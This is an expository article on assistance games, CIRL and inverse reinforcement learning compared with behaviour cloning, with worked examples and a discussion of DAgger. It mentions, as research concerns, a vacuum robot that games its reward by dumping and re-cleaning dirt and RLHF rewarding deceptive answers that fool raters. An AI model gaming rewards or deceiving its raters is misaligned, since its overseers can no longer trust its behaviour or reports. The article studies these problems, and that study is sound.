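# Assistance games and the case for learning human preferences rather than imitating behaviour

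## Policies, rewards and demonstrations

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it to study machines that infer what people want and then plan how to achieve it. The main alternative is imitation, in which the machine learns to do what people do. Both kinds of machine learn from human behaviour, but they can act quite differently after learning from the same behaviour.

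Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the computer scientists who developed the theory, gave an example in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. A robot watches a woman wash her face and fetch a coffee. If the robot copies her, it washes its own face. If it infers that she values coffee and adopts that goal as its own, it gets a coffee and tries to drink it. A robot acting as her assistant would have her coffee ready by the time she finished washing. Hadfield-Menell attributed both mistakes to a naive use of inferred goals, in which the robot pursues them for itself, although a robot could also make the first mistake by copying her without inferring any goals.

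### A small decision problem

Comparing these designs requires some vocabulary from the theory of sequential decisions, which a shopping problem can introduce. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) works through an exercise in managing stock. Suppose the stock is bags of coffee in the woman's cupboard.

The *state* is the number of bags on the shelf, which is 0, 1 or 2 because the cupboard holds no more. The *action* is the number of bags she buys that week. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state. Her household wants no bag with probability 0.1, one bag with probability 0.7 and two with probability 0.2, and unused bags stay in the cupboard. The *reward* is a score for what happens, expressed here as a cost, which is a reward with a minus sign. Each bag she buys costs 1, and any gap between the number of bags on the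 shelf and the number the household wants costs the square of that gap, so running two short is four times as bad as running one short. Problems of this form are called Markov decision processes, and their defining feature is that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

Rewards arrive over time, so the theory needs a way to add them up. The *discounted return* is the sum

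r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten weeks away counts for about a third of the same reward today. With γ at 1, as in the coffee problem, every week counts alike.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each state. *Planning* means computing a good action from the reward function and a model of how the world responds. In the three-week coffee problem, planning starts with the last week and works backwards. If the cupboard is empty in the last week, buying nothing has an expected cost of 1.5, buying one bag 1.3 and buying two bags 3.1, so one bag is best. In the second week, the comparison must also include the effect of any coffee left for the third. Buying one bag then beats buying none by 0.3 instead of 0.2, because there is a one-in-ten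 chance that nobody wants the bag and it is still there in the third week. Continuing back to the first week gives the same rule for all three weeks: buy one bag when the cupboard is empty, otherwise buy nothing. Starting from an empty cupboard, this rule has an expected total cost of 3.7.

The backward step has a general form. Write V(s) for the *value* of a state s, the best expected return from s onwards. Then

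V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of the next state ]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward. When a problem has no last week to start from, an algorithm called value iteration begins with arbitrary values and applies this step repeatedly. The values converge on the correct ones, and the best action in each state is then the one that attains the maximum.

### Learning from the shopper

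Now suppose that a machine observes the woman's shopping and has to make something of it.

*Behaviour cloning* takes a record of situations and the actions the person chose in them, and produces a policy. It is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program adjusts a function until its predicted actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. From her shopping, it would produce a table with three entries (empty, buy one; one bag, buy none; two bags, buy none). It requires neither a reward function nor a model of how the world responds.

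*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes the same record and produces a reward function that explains it. It also needs an assumption about how well she chooses. Hadfield-Menell described it on AXRP as the opposite of planning, which turns a reward function into a course of action. A planning step usually follows, because a reward function alone doesn't produce behaviour.

A person's past behaviour is seldom enough to determine their preferences. In the coffee problem, the machine may be unsure how heavily the woman weighs money against a mismatched shelf. Her true weight is 1, but the same shopping rule is best for any weight from 0 up to 1.2. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the price of coffee stays the same. Her past shopping fits a weight of 0.5 as well as a weight of 1, but if the price doubles, a person with a weight of 1 should stop buying coffee altogether, while a person with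 a weight of 0.5 should carry on as before.

*Assistance* handles this by leaving the machine uncertain about what the person wants. The machine starts with a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have, called its belief, along with a model of the world and a human model that links preferences to behaviour. It then observes the person's actions as they happen, and the output is a policy for the machine's own actions, which score well only if they serve the person. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot build with blocks. The human has one of two target shapes in mind, and the robot updates its probabilities after every human move. The formal definition of the game is fuller and also covers how the person responds to the machine.

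An assistance robot differs from the coffee-drinking robot because its fixed objective is to serve the human. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wrote that "we don't want the robot to want coffee". They considered this flaw easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising reward for the human and having it learn more about what that reward is.

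Researchers use the term "imitation learning" inconsistently. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, count inverse reinforcement learning as a branch of imitation learning, as do Gammelli and colleagues. The survey separates the branches by whether they address how an expert acts or why. Reserving "imitation" for learning the policy directly makes the contrast with preference learning easier to state and puts inverse reinforcement learning on the preference side.

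### Agents and stored rules

People often call these systems agents, a word with a broad and a narrow sense. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines an agent broadly, as an entity that perceives and acts. That definition includes a thermostat and the cloned shopping table. The narrow sense comes from the theory of rational choice, which Russell traces from Aristotle onwards. In that theory, an action is rational if it can be expected to achieve one's objectives. Calling a machine an agent in this sense attributes to it beliefs (probabilities about the state of the world), an objective, and a procedure that selects actions by their expected effect on the objective.

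The assistant sketched above fits the narrower description by construction. An engineer can point to the probabilities over what the woman values, the payoff, and the calculation that combines them. The cloned table contains only three pairs of situation and action. When the price of coffee doubles, the table still prescribes one bag for an empty cupboard. The assistant's calculation either gives a different answer or shows that the answer depends on something the assistant has not yet learned about her, which is a reason to ask.

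A policy and an agent with beliefs and objectives can be indistinguishable from the outside for a long time. Gammelli and colleagues allow a policy to be anything from a lookup table to a procedure that runs an explicit search, and an engineer can plan once and store the result as a table. Describing a system as an agent becomes useful when circumstances change, because it lets us predict behaviour in situations that no record covers. The distinction is harder to make with a large neural network, since the numbers inside it are not labelled as beliefs or objectives.

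### How language-model assistants learn

Training for the most widely used AI assistants today begins with imitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage, called pretraining, in which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio to produce a "base model". For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that such models process. In the terms of the coffee problem, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. Learning to predict the next token is then behaviour cloning on an enormous record. The demonstrators are mostly people, but Anthropic also lists synthetic text in the training data.

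A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model given a quiz question may well produce another, because quiz questions usually follow one another in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning changes this by training the model on instructions paired with good responses. This is still imitation, but of a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens supervised fine-tuning to behaviour cloning because both learn from expert demonstrations without an explicit reward.

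Developers introduce rewards afterwards, through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer, or whether code passes its tests. Much recent work on reasoning relies on some form of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI reports in the documentation for GPT-5.5 (2026) that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer.

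A single assistant can be trained both by copying people and by learning what they value, so this distinction does not sort today's products into two groups. RLHF is a form of preference learning because it infers a reward function from human choices, whereas a program that checks sums infers nobody's preferences. Neither amounts to assistance as defined above. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) object that RLHF does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about what a particular user wants, because training towards highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions. They add that raters can be fooled, which rewards deceptive answers. They also object that code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot merely predict the user's actions, when an assistant's actions should complement them, a point that recalls the example of the washed face. These arguments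 concern incentives, and how strongly those incentives affect a given product has to be measured.

### Three yardsticks

Whether it is better to copy or to infer depends on what one measures, and three quantities matter most.

*Decision optimality* is how close the chosen actions come to the best achievable for the person. It is measured by her actual reward, not by how closely the actions resemble her behaviour or how well they score on a reward function that the machine inferred wrongly. In the coffee problem, starting from an empty cupboard, a policy of never buying costs 4.5 over three weeks, against 3.7 for the best rule, so it falls short by 0.8. The benchmark must be chosen with some care, because a machine that first has to learn what she values cannot be expected to match, from the first week, a planner that already knows.

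*Learning speed* is how few observations or interactions a system needs before it makes good decisions. If the woman never makes a mistake, three observations, one for each level of stock, are enough to clone her shopping rule. Reinforcement learning from trial and error is far slower, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say it needs thousands or often millions of steps. Such counts are misleading unless the unit is clear. A million steps in a simulator may take an afternoon, while a busy person may not be willing to give a hundred corrections.

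*Decision speed* is how little computation or time each decision takes once the system is in use. A trained imitation policy does well by this measure. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a compact neural network can run with fixed memory and prediction time. Exact planning scales badly because it must work out a value for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities the state describes. A household with ten relevant quantities, each at one of ten levels, has ten billion states. The tolerable delay depends on the job. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, the route planner runs about 10 times a second and the flight controller about 200 times a second. A method that needs a twentieth of a second per decision would be fast enough for the route planner but ten times too slow for the flight controller.

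## What an assistance game is

The shopping assistant starts work without knowing how much the woman minds spending money, and it may still be unsure months later. Russell argues that this uncertainty should be part of the design, though an engineer might want to remove it before switching the machine on. Assistance games express his argument mathematically.

### The argument for an uncertain objective

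In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people supply an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. For example, a route planner is given a cost function to minimise, and a reinforcement learner is given a reward to maximise.

Russell's next premise is that people cannot write their objectives down completely and correctly once a machine leaves artificial settings such as a Go board. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A weak planner might never find this policy, so better planning can make a flawed objective more damaging. Russell thinks that a highly competent machine and an imperfectly stated objective are enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the machine never develops goals of its own.

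People do, however, reveal a lot about what they want. Russell counts choices, commands, requests and permissions as evidence, along with inaction, the things people make and the social structures they live in. If a machine's job is to satisfy preferences that exist only in people, and it can learn about them only from such evidence, it should treat its objective as unknown. Statisticians call this a latent variable, which an observer cannot see directly but which influences what the observer does see. The machine keeps a belief about the variable's value and revises that belief as evidence arrives.

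The argument depends mainly on the premise that people cannot write their objectives down completely, and Russell accepts that this has exceptions. Where people can state everything relevant within the machine's scope of action, the standard model works, and he treats it as a special case of the new one. A harder difficulty is that an engineer still has to specify a list of possible preferences, a starting probability for each, and a model of the human. If the woman's true preference is missing from the list, no amount of evidence will lead the machine to it. Assistance games therefore replace one specification problem with another, which is easier in one respect because evidence can correct a poor starting probability but not a fixed objective.

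### Acting on the whole belief

A machine with a belief about the objective could pursue only the most likely one. The coffee problem shows what it would lose by doing so. Suppose the price of a bag has doubled to 2, the cupboard is empty, and one week remains. The assistant gives probability 0.6 to the woman weighting money at 0.5 and 0.4 to her weighting it at 1. Buying nothing leads to a loss of 1.5 in either case. Buying one bag leads to a loss of 1.3 if her weight is 0.5 and 2.3 if it is 1.

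The most likely weight is 0.5, and a machine that assumes it will buy a bag. But over the whole belief, buying a bag has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 1.7, which is 0.2 more than buying nothing, so the assistant should buy nothing. The weight is probably 0.5, but buying a bag would raise the cost more if it isn't than it would lower the cost if it is.

The general result follows from the definition of a maximum. Write b for the belief, θ (theta) for the unknown preferences, a* for the action with the highest expected reward under b, and â for the action that is best for some single guess at θ. Then

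E_b[ R(a*; θ) ] ≥ E_b[ R(â; θ) ]

because â was one of the actions available when a* was chosen. The inequality concerns expectations under the machine's own belief. It becomes a statement about how well the person actually fares only if the belief is well specified, which means that preferences really do occur with the probabilities the machine assigns to them. If nine in ten such shoppers had a weight of 0.5, buying a bag would cost 1.4 on average and the best guess would win. In this example the two actions break even at a true proportion of 0.8.

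*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants in puzzles with doors, keys and gems. The first minimises expected cost over its whole belief about the player's goal. The second draws a single goal at random from the same belief and follows the best plan for it. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, the first assistant kept both reachable. In the one multiplayer puzzle where the goal inference was inaccurate, the first assistant failed, while the second sometimes drew a goal that led it to give the right help.

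An assistant that can get more evidence about the woman's weight needs its full belief about that weight, not just the average. Russell acknowledges that an engineer can always average away uncertainty that nothing will ever resolve, leaving an ordinary problem with a definite objective. In the coffee example, the average weight is 0.7, and a machine certain of that weight would buy nothing, as the uncertain assistant does. But if the assistant could learn the woman's weight before shopping, it would buy a bag in one case and not in the other, and the expected cost would fall from 1.5 to 1.38. Her answer is therefore worth 0.12, though a machine certain of the average would assign no value to asking.

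### The formal definition

An earlier paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), contains much of the idea. In its model, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the total reward from the person's point of view. Laidlaw and colleagues, who developed AssistanceZero, a recent method for solving assistance games at larger scale, name this work among the origins of the approach.

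Fern and colleagues also proved how quickly an assistant can identify a person's goal in a restricted version of their model. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers help with one possible action, such as opening a particular door. It earns a point if that action is acceptable to the person. A simple rule is to offer the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their starting probabilities. Each wrong offer then at least halves the total probability of the remaining goals. With 1,000 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most nine mistakes before it finds the right one. The proof assumes that a wrong offer does no harm and that the person always accepts useful help.

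In that model the person is part of the environment and follows a fixed policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player, whose policy can adapt to the robot. The table below lists the components of their game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and the last column applies them to a small example from their paper, in which a human and a robot make office supplies.

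| Symbol | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, visible to both players | Numbers of paperclips and staples, and the round |
| A^H | The human's actions | Make 2 paperclips, 1 of each, or 2 staples |
| A^R | The robot's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| T | Probability of the next state, given the state and both actions | New items join the stock and the round advances |
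| Θ | Possible values of the preference parameter θ, which only the human sees | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | Reward, which depends on θ and goes to both players | θ per paperclip and 1 − θ per staple |
| P₀ | Prior distribution over the starting state and θ, known to both | All values of θ equally likely |
| γ | Discount factor | 1, so both rounds count alike |

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At each step both players observe the state, choose actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. Some later versions let the human move first at each step. The aim is to find the pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises

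E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ) ]

with the expectation taken over the draw of θ as well as over events in the world. Nothing in this formula mentions teaching or learning. Both can arise because the human gets more reward if the robot knows θ, and so does the robot.

### What an action reveals

After each human action, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(action | state, θ)

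The symbol ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The last factor is the human model. Suppose that, at the doubled price, shoppers with a weight of 0.5 buy nothing a fifth of the time and shoppers with a weight of 1 buy nothing four-fifths of the time. If the assistant sees the woman buy nothing, the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the probability that her weight is 1 rises from 0.4 to about 0.73.

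The human model is harder to obtain in an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that the meaning of an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. Her policy may also depend on how she expects the robot to interpret her. The definition therefore requires a pair of policies that are consistent with each other.

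Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the search for the best pair to a problem with one decision-maker, even though each player must reason about what the other knows. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a complete rule, such as "make two paperclips if θ is above 0.6, otherwise make two staples". The human then applies the rule to the value of θ, which only she knows.

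The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process with part of the state hidden. Here the hidden part is θ, which never changes. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can discard the history of the game once it has updated that belief. Reducing the game to a POMDP makes it exponentially easier to solve than a general cooperative game with private information, although exact solutions still require a lot of computation.

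A real kitchen or office has no coordinator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program both parties with a prearranged pair of policies, and they leave open how two independent actors would arrive at policies that fit together. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a version in which the human and the assistant interact many times. The human sees something about the world that the assistant does not, and the assistant sees only the human's actions. They present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for such games, and measure them by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair achieved and what the best joint policies would have achieved in hindsight.

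### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies game is small enough to solve by hand, and it shows why a human who shares the robot's payoff might stop behaving like an expert. In the first of its two rounds, the human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone in the second.

Suppose the human considers only her own round and makes whatever is worth most to her. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is always worth 1. Unless θ is 0.5, either two paperclips or two staples are worth more than 1, so she never strictly prefers one of each.

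A robot that understands this and sees two paperclips concludes that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. It will learn nothing further, so it can safely act on the mean. If the mean is m, 90 paperclips are worth 90m and the mixed batch is worth 50, so paperclips are the better choice whenever m exceeds 5/9. Since 0.75 is above that threshold, the robot makes 90 paperclips. The two rounds together are then worth 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, or 92(1 − θ) when she prefers staples. The larger of θ and 1 − θ averages 0.75, so the expected total is 92 × 0.75 = 69.

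A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1, but a robot that reads the mixed pair as near-indifference will make 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 in her own round to gain 4.1 in the robot's.

Making one of each is better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). It is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). She should therefore make one of each when θ is between these thresholds.

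The robot's policy is also a best response to the human's. After the human makes one of each item, the robot's expected value of θ is 0.5, so making 50 of each is worth 50 on average, while making 90 of either one is worth only 45. After the human makes two paperclips, the expected value is about 0.78, and making 90 paperclips is still the best choice. So neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

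The improvement is greatest at θ = 0.5, where the total rises from 46 to 51, and falls to zero at each threshold. Averaged over all values of θ, the improvement is ½ × 10/92 × 5 = 25/92, or about 0.27, which raises the expected total from 69 to 69.27. Even a robot that knew θ from the start could achieve only 69.28.

The gain is only about 0.4%. Ordinary expert behaviour helps far more, because a robot that saw nothing would make 50 of each and the expected total would be 51.5. If the human taught too often, making the mixed pair whenever θ fell in the middle third of the range, the total would drop to 68.1, which is less than she gets without teaching. Still, the example shows that a demonstrator who wants the robot to do well has a reason to violate the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that she acts as if no robot were watching.

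The robot cannot literally copy the human's action, because the robot cannot make two paperclips and the human cannot make 90. A designer could supply a translation table that matches two paperclips to 90 paperclips and one of each to 50 of each. The table would work perfectly, but only because the designer had already worked out what each action is for.

### Demonstrations chosen to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger problem, with simulated humans. The world was a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. During the first half of each game, the human steered a robot while the robot's learning program observed. The program then started from a random position and had to steer for itself. It used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from the features of the observed path.

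The experiment compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert took the path with the highest reward, while the teacher balanced the path's reward against how closely its features matched those the robot would expect from someone with the true preferences. In one illustrated case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The teacher visited both valuable areas, and the robot learned a much more accurate map of the rewards.

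The researchers drew 500 random sets of preferences and tried both kinds of demonstration on each, with rewards built from either 3 or 10 features. They measured the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true preferences, and two distances between the inferred and true preferences. Teaching did better on all three measures (F > 962, p < 0.0001). On the two distances, its advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. The researchers took this as a sign that simpler preferences are easier to teach.

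A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human's behaviour to be. The robot's loss was smallest at intermediate settings. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the human's path. If it expected optimal behaviour, many different preferences predicted the same path, so the human had no way to show the robot which of them were correct.

These results leave little doubt that informative demonstrations help this kind of learner. But they cannot show whether people would produce such demonstrations, because the simulated teacher was designed to take the robot's learning method into account.

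### Whether people teach as the model assumes

A robot that expects to be taught will read more into what people do, and it can draw the wrong conclusion if they are not teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that wants to know whether it may walk on the grass and sees a person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes that the person just wants to get somewhere and might take the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed, so it moves from even odds to a probability of two-thirds that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is teaching and would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

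Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mismatches is never worse than the other. In any game with a shared payoff, the pairs rank as follows:

teaching human, pragmatic robot ≥ teaching human, literal robot ≥ literal human, literal robot ≥ literal human, pragmatic robot

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching human. The second holds because teaching is supposed to improve results with a literal robot, and the third because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. A designer who is unsure which kind of human to expect therefore risks less by building a literal robot.

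They then turned to demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment by other researchers. The participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half the experiment, people only had to score points. In the other half, they also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch their demonstration. When teaching, people more often visited several safe colours and looped back over safe tiles.

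Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to both kinds of robot and checked how often each identified the right reward function. As the proof predicts, a pragmatic robot learning from literal people did significantly worse than a literal robot learning from people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

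Part of the explanation is that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of participants in the literal condition, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

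A more accurate model of people did not fix the problem either. Milli and Dragan explain that predicting behaviour and inferring preferences from it are different tasks, and give an example with nine observations and two models. The first model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that the second does. But given that behaviour, it assigns the true preferences a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second.

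The study undermines one use of the theory more than its central claim. People did change their demonstrations when they were paid for a learner's success, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted, but the attempt to exploit this with an exact model of how people teach failed. The evidence comes from one small task, and the participants believed they were teaching another person, so how people teach robots could differ in either direction.

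*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives a reason not to settle for literal robots. In its block-building game, a human and a robot each have one more block to place. A squat shape needs both blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. A human who wants the squat shape places her block at the side. A literal human who wants the tall shape does so half the time, because either order suits her. If the robot starts with probability b on the squat shape and sees a block placed at the side, its belief rises only to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one-third, that is still less than one-half, so the robot finishes the tall shape whatever she does, even if she wants the squat one.

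A pragmatic robot reasons that a human who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the squat shape. She loses nothing by signalling this way, unlike the paperclip maker, who makes a small sacrifice. The paper proves that if the human can signal every goal with its own distinct action without losing anything, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies. It also argues that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, and so leave people with more control, even when the robots' model of the human is inaccurate.

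The last claim needs qualification. Each correctly placed block scores 1 and each misplaced block loses 1. Suppose the tall shape has probability 0.8. A teaching human with a pragmatic robot scores 2 on average, and a literal robot scores 1.6 with either kind of human. A pragmatic robot with a literal human scores 1.2, because half the humans who want the tall shape put a block at the side and get the squat one. Milli and Dragan rank the pairings in the same order. The pragmatic robot does respond more to the human's actions, but it also responds to signals she never meant to send.

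### Learning first or learning while acting

A robot can learn a reward function in one phase and act on it in another, as in the office-supplies game and, usually, in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Alternatively, a single policy can cover both learning and acting, so that the robot considers its later actions when it chooses questions, and the answers it may get later when it chooses actions. Rohin Shah and colleagues made this distinction in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) and argued that several useful behaviours follow from the combined design.

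In an assistance game, the assistant has reason to ask only questions whose answers could affect its decisions. At the original price of coffee, it should buy a bag whether the woman's weight is 0.5 or 1, so asking her which is right is worth nothing. After the price doubles, the same question is worth 0.12. A system rewarded in training for learning an accurate reward function would have reason to ask in both cases. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies the same point to an assistant that can learn about people's biases as well as their preferences, and that concentrates on the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

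Another is asking when the answer matters. Suppose the price has a one-half probability of returning to normal before the next shopping trip, and the annoyance of being asked a question lowers the woman's payoff by 0.1. Asking today is a mistake, because the answer has only an even chance of being useful and so is worth 0.06 on average. If the assistant waits until it knows the price, it can ask only if coffee is still expensive, when the answer is worth 0.12. An assistant with a separate learning phase has to finish learning before it knows which questions will be relevant.

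The combined design also affects what a robot does while it waits for an answer. If the woman is out and the assistant doesn't know whether she wants her coffee ground for an espresso machine or a filter, it can buy whole beans and leave the grinding until she returns. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies a formal version in which the assistant learns the true reward function only after some delay. Until then the human does nothing, and afterwards the assistant follows the best policy for the reward it has learned. During the delay, its best policy trades off expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible rewards later. Russell draws similar conclusions from work on assistance games, expecting an uncertain robot to avoid changing things whose value it does not know and to favour actions that leave the human with more options. The off-switch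 game is a related model of when such a robot would let a person turn it off.

If the belief is well specified and the planning is exact, the combined design cannot do worse in expectation than learning first and acting later, because a single policy can do all its learning at the start. Real systems do not fully meet either condition. Learning first also lets people examine and test the finished reward function before any machine acts on it.

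The benefit of the combined design depends on how readily people reveal what they want. Fern and colleagues expect that in many tasks a person's first few actions will reveal the goal, so an assistant can do well by watching, without planning to gather information. They also construct tasks in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing until the end, when it is too late to help.

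## What copying behaviour achieves and where it stops

An engineer building the assistant described so far has to supply a list of possible preferences, a starting probability for each, a model of human behaviour and a way to plan. Any of these can be wrong. Behaviour cloning needs only a record of what someone did, which makes it a good choice for many tasks.

### What imitation does without

An engineer who clones the woman's shopping doesn't have to decide how much an empty cupboard bothers her or how often her household wants two bags. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual reason for working this way, which is that people can often demonstrate a task they couldn't program. One early example it describes is ALVINN, a driving system from 1988 that turned camera images into steering. The system's neural network had one hidden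 layer of five units, and the system drove across North America.

Cloning also doesn't require a theory of human error. To learn from the woman buying nothing, the assistant had to assume how often each type of shopper does so, and a wrong assumption would have misled it. A clone doesn't need that assumption because it doesn't infer why she bought nothing.

Demonstrators can also be algorithms, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe as often slow and built for particular cases. A network trained on the output of such an algorithm can handle far larger problems than the algorithm itself could in practice.

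The most interesting advantage of copying behaviour is that it can preserve restraints nobody thought to write down. The cost function in the coffee problem counts money and mismatched shelves. A planner with that cost function would take a bag from the neighbour's cupboard if that action were available, since the coffee is free. The woman never does this, so a clone of her has no tendency to do it either, and the engineer doesn't have to list theft as something to avoid. Similarly, a clone of a human cleaner would not learn to dump dirt on the floor to clean it up again. The clone picks up restraint along with skill because both are present in the behaviour, though whether it also acquires the goals behind the restraint is a separate question. This protection lasts only as long as the copy is accurate, and a copy can become less accurate as a task goes on.

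### How small errors add up

A policy's mistakes change the situations it encounters next, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next input. If a driving policy trained to copy a human drifts towards the kerb, its camera shows a view of the road that the human never recorded, because the human stayed in the middle. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake.

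Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε (epsilon) be the clone's error rate, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. The chance of at least one error during the task is then at most Tε. After the first error the clone may be somewhere unfamiliar and do everything wrong, which costs at most T. Multiplying the two gives

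extra cost of the clone ≤ T²ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. The total loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so the bound adds no information. Reducing it to 1 through accuracy alone would require an error rate of one in ten thousand.

The bound is pessimistic, but some clones do perform that badly. A clone might always get the first of 100 steps wrong but get the other 99 right whenever it is in the situations the expert would reach. Its average error rate on the expert's situations is 1%, but if the first mistake is irreversible, it fails at every step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a less extreme example, in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time and errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own previous output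 instead, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

### Corrections on the learner's own states

Ross and his colleagues address this by collecting the expert's advice in the situations the learner actually reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), begins with ordinary cloning. The clone then attempts the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it encountered. The algorithm adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the version that performs best in validation.

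The improved bound uses a different error rate and a new quantity. Now ε is the error rate on the situations that the learner itself meets. The new quantity, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

extra cost ≤ uTε

For ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, this gives a bound of 1. But if one mistake can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as 100, and the bound returns to 100. DAgger helps when an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes, because the learner can then learn to recover too.

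The comparison of 100 with 1 also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. A 1% error rate is harder to achieve on the learner's own situations than on the expert's, and possibly none of the policies under consideration achieves it. The full guarantee for DAgger also adds a constant to the bound and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round added about 1,000 examples, or one lap. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a bad position. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. The test was forgiving in one respect, because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

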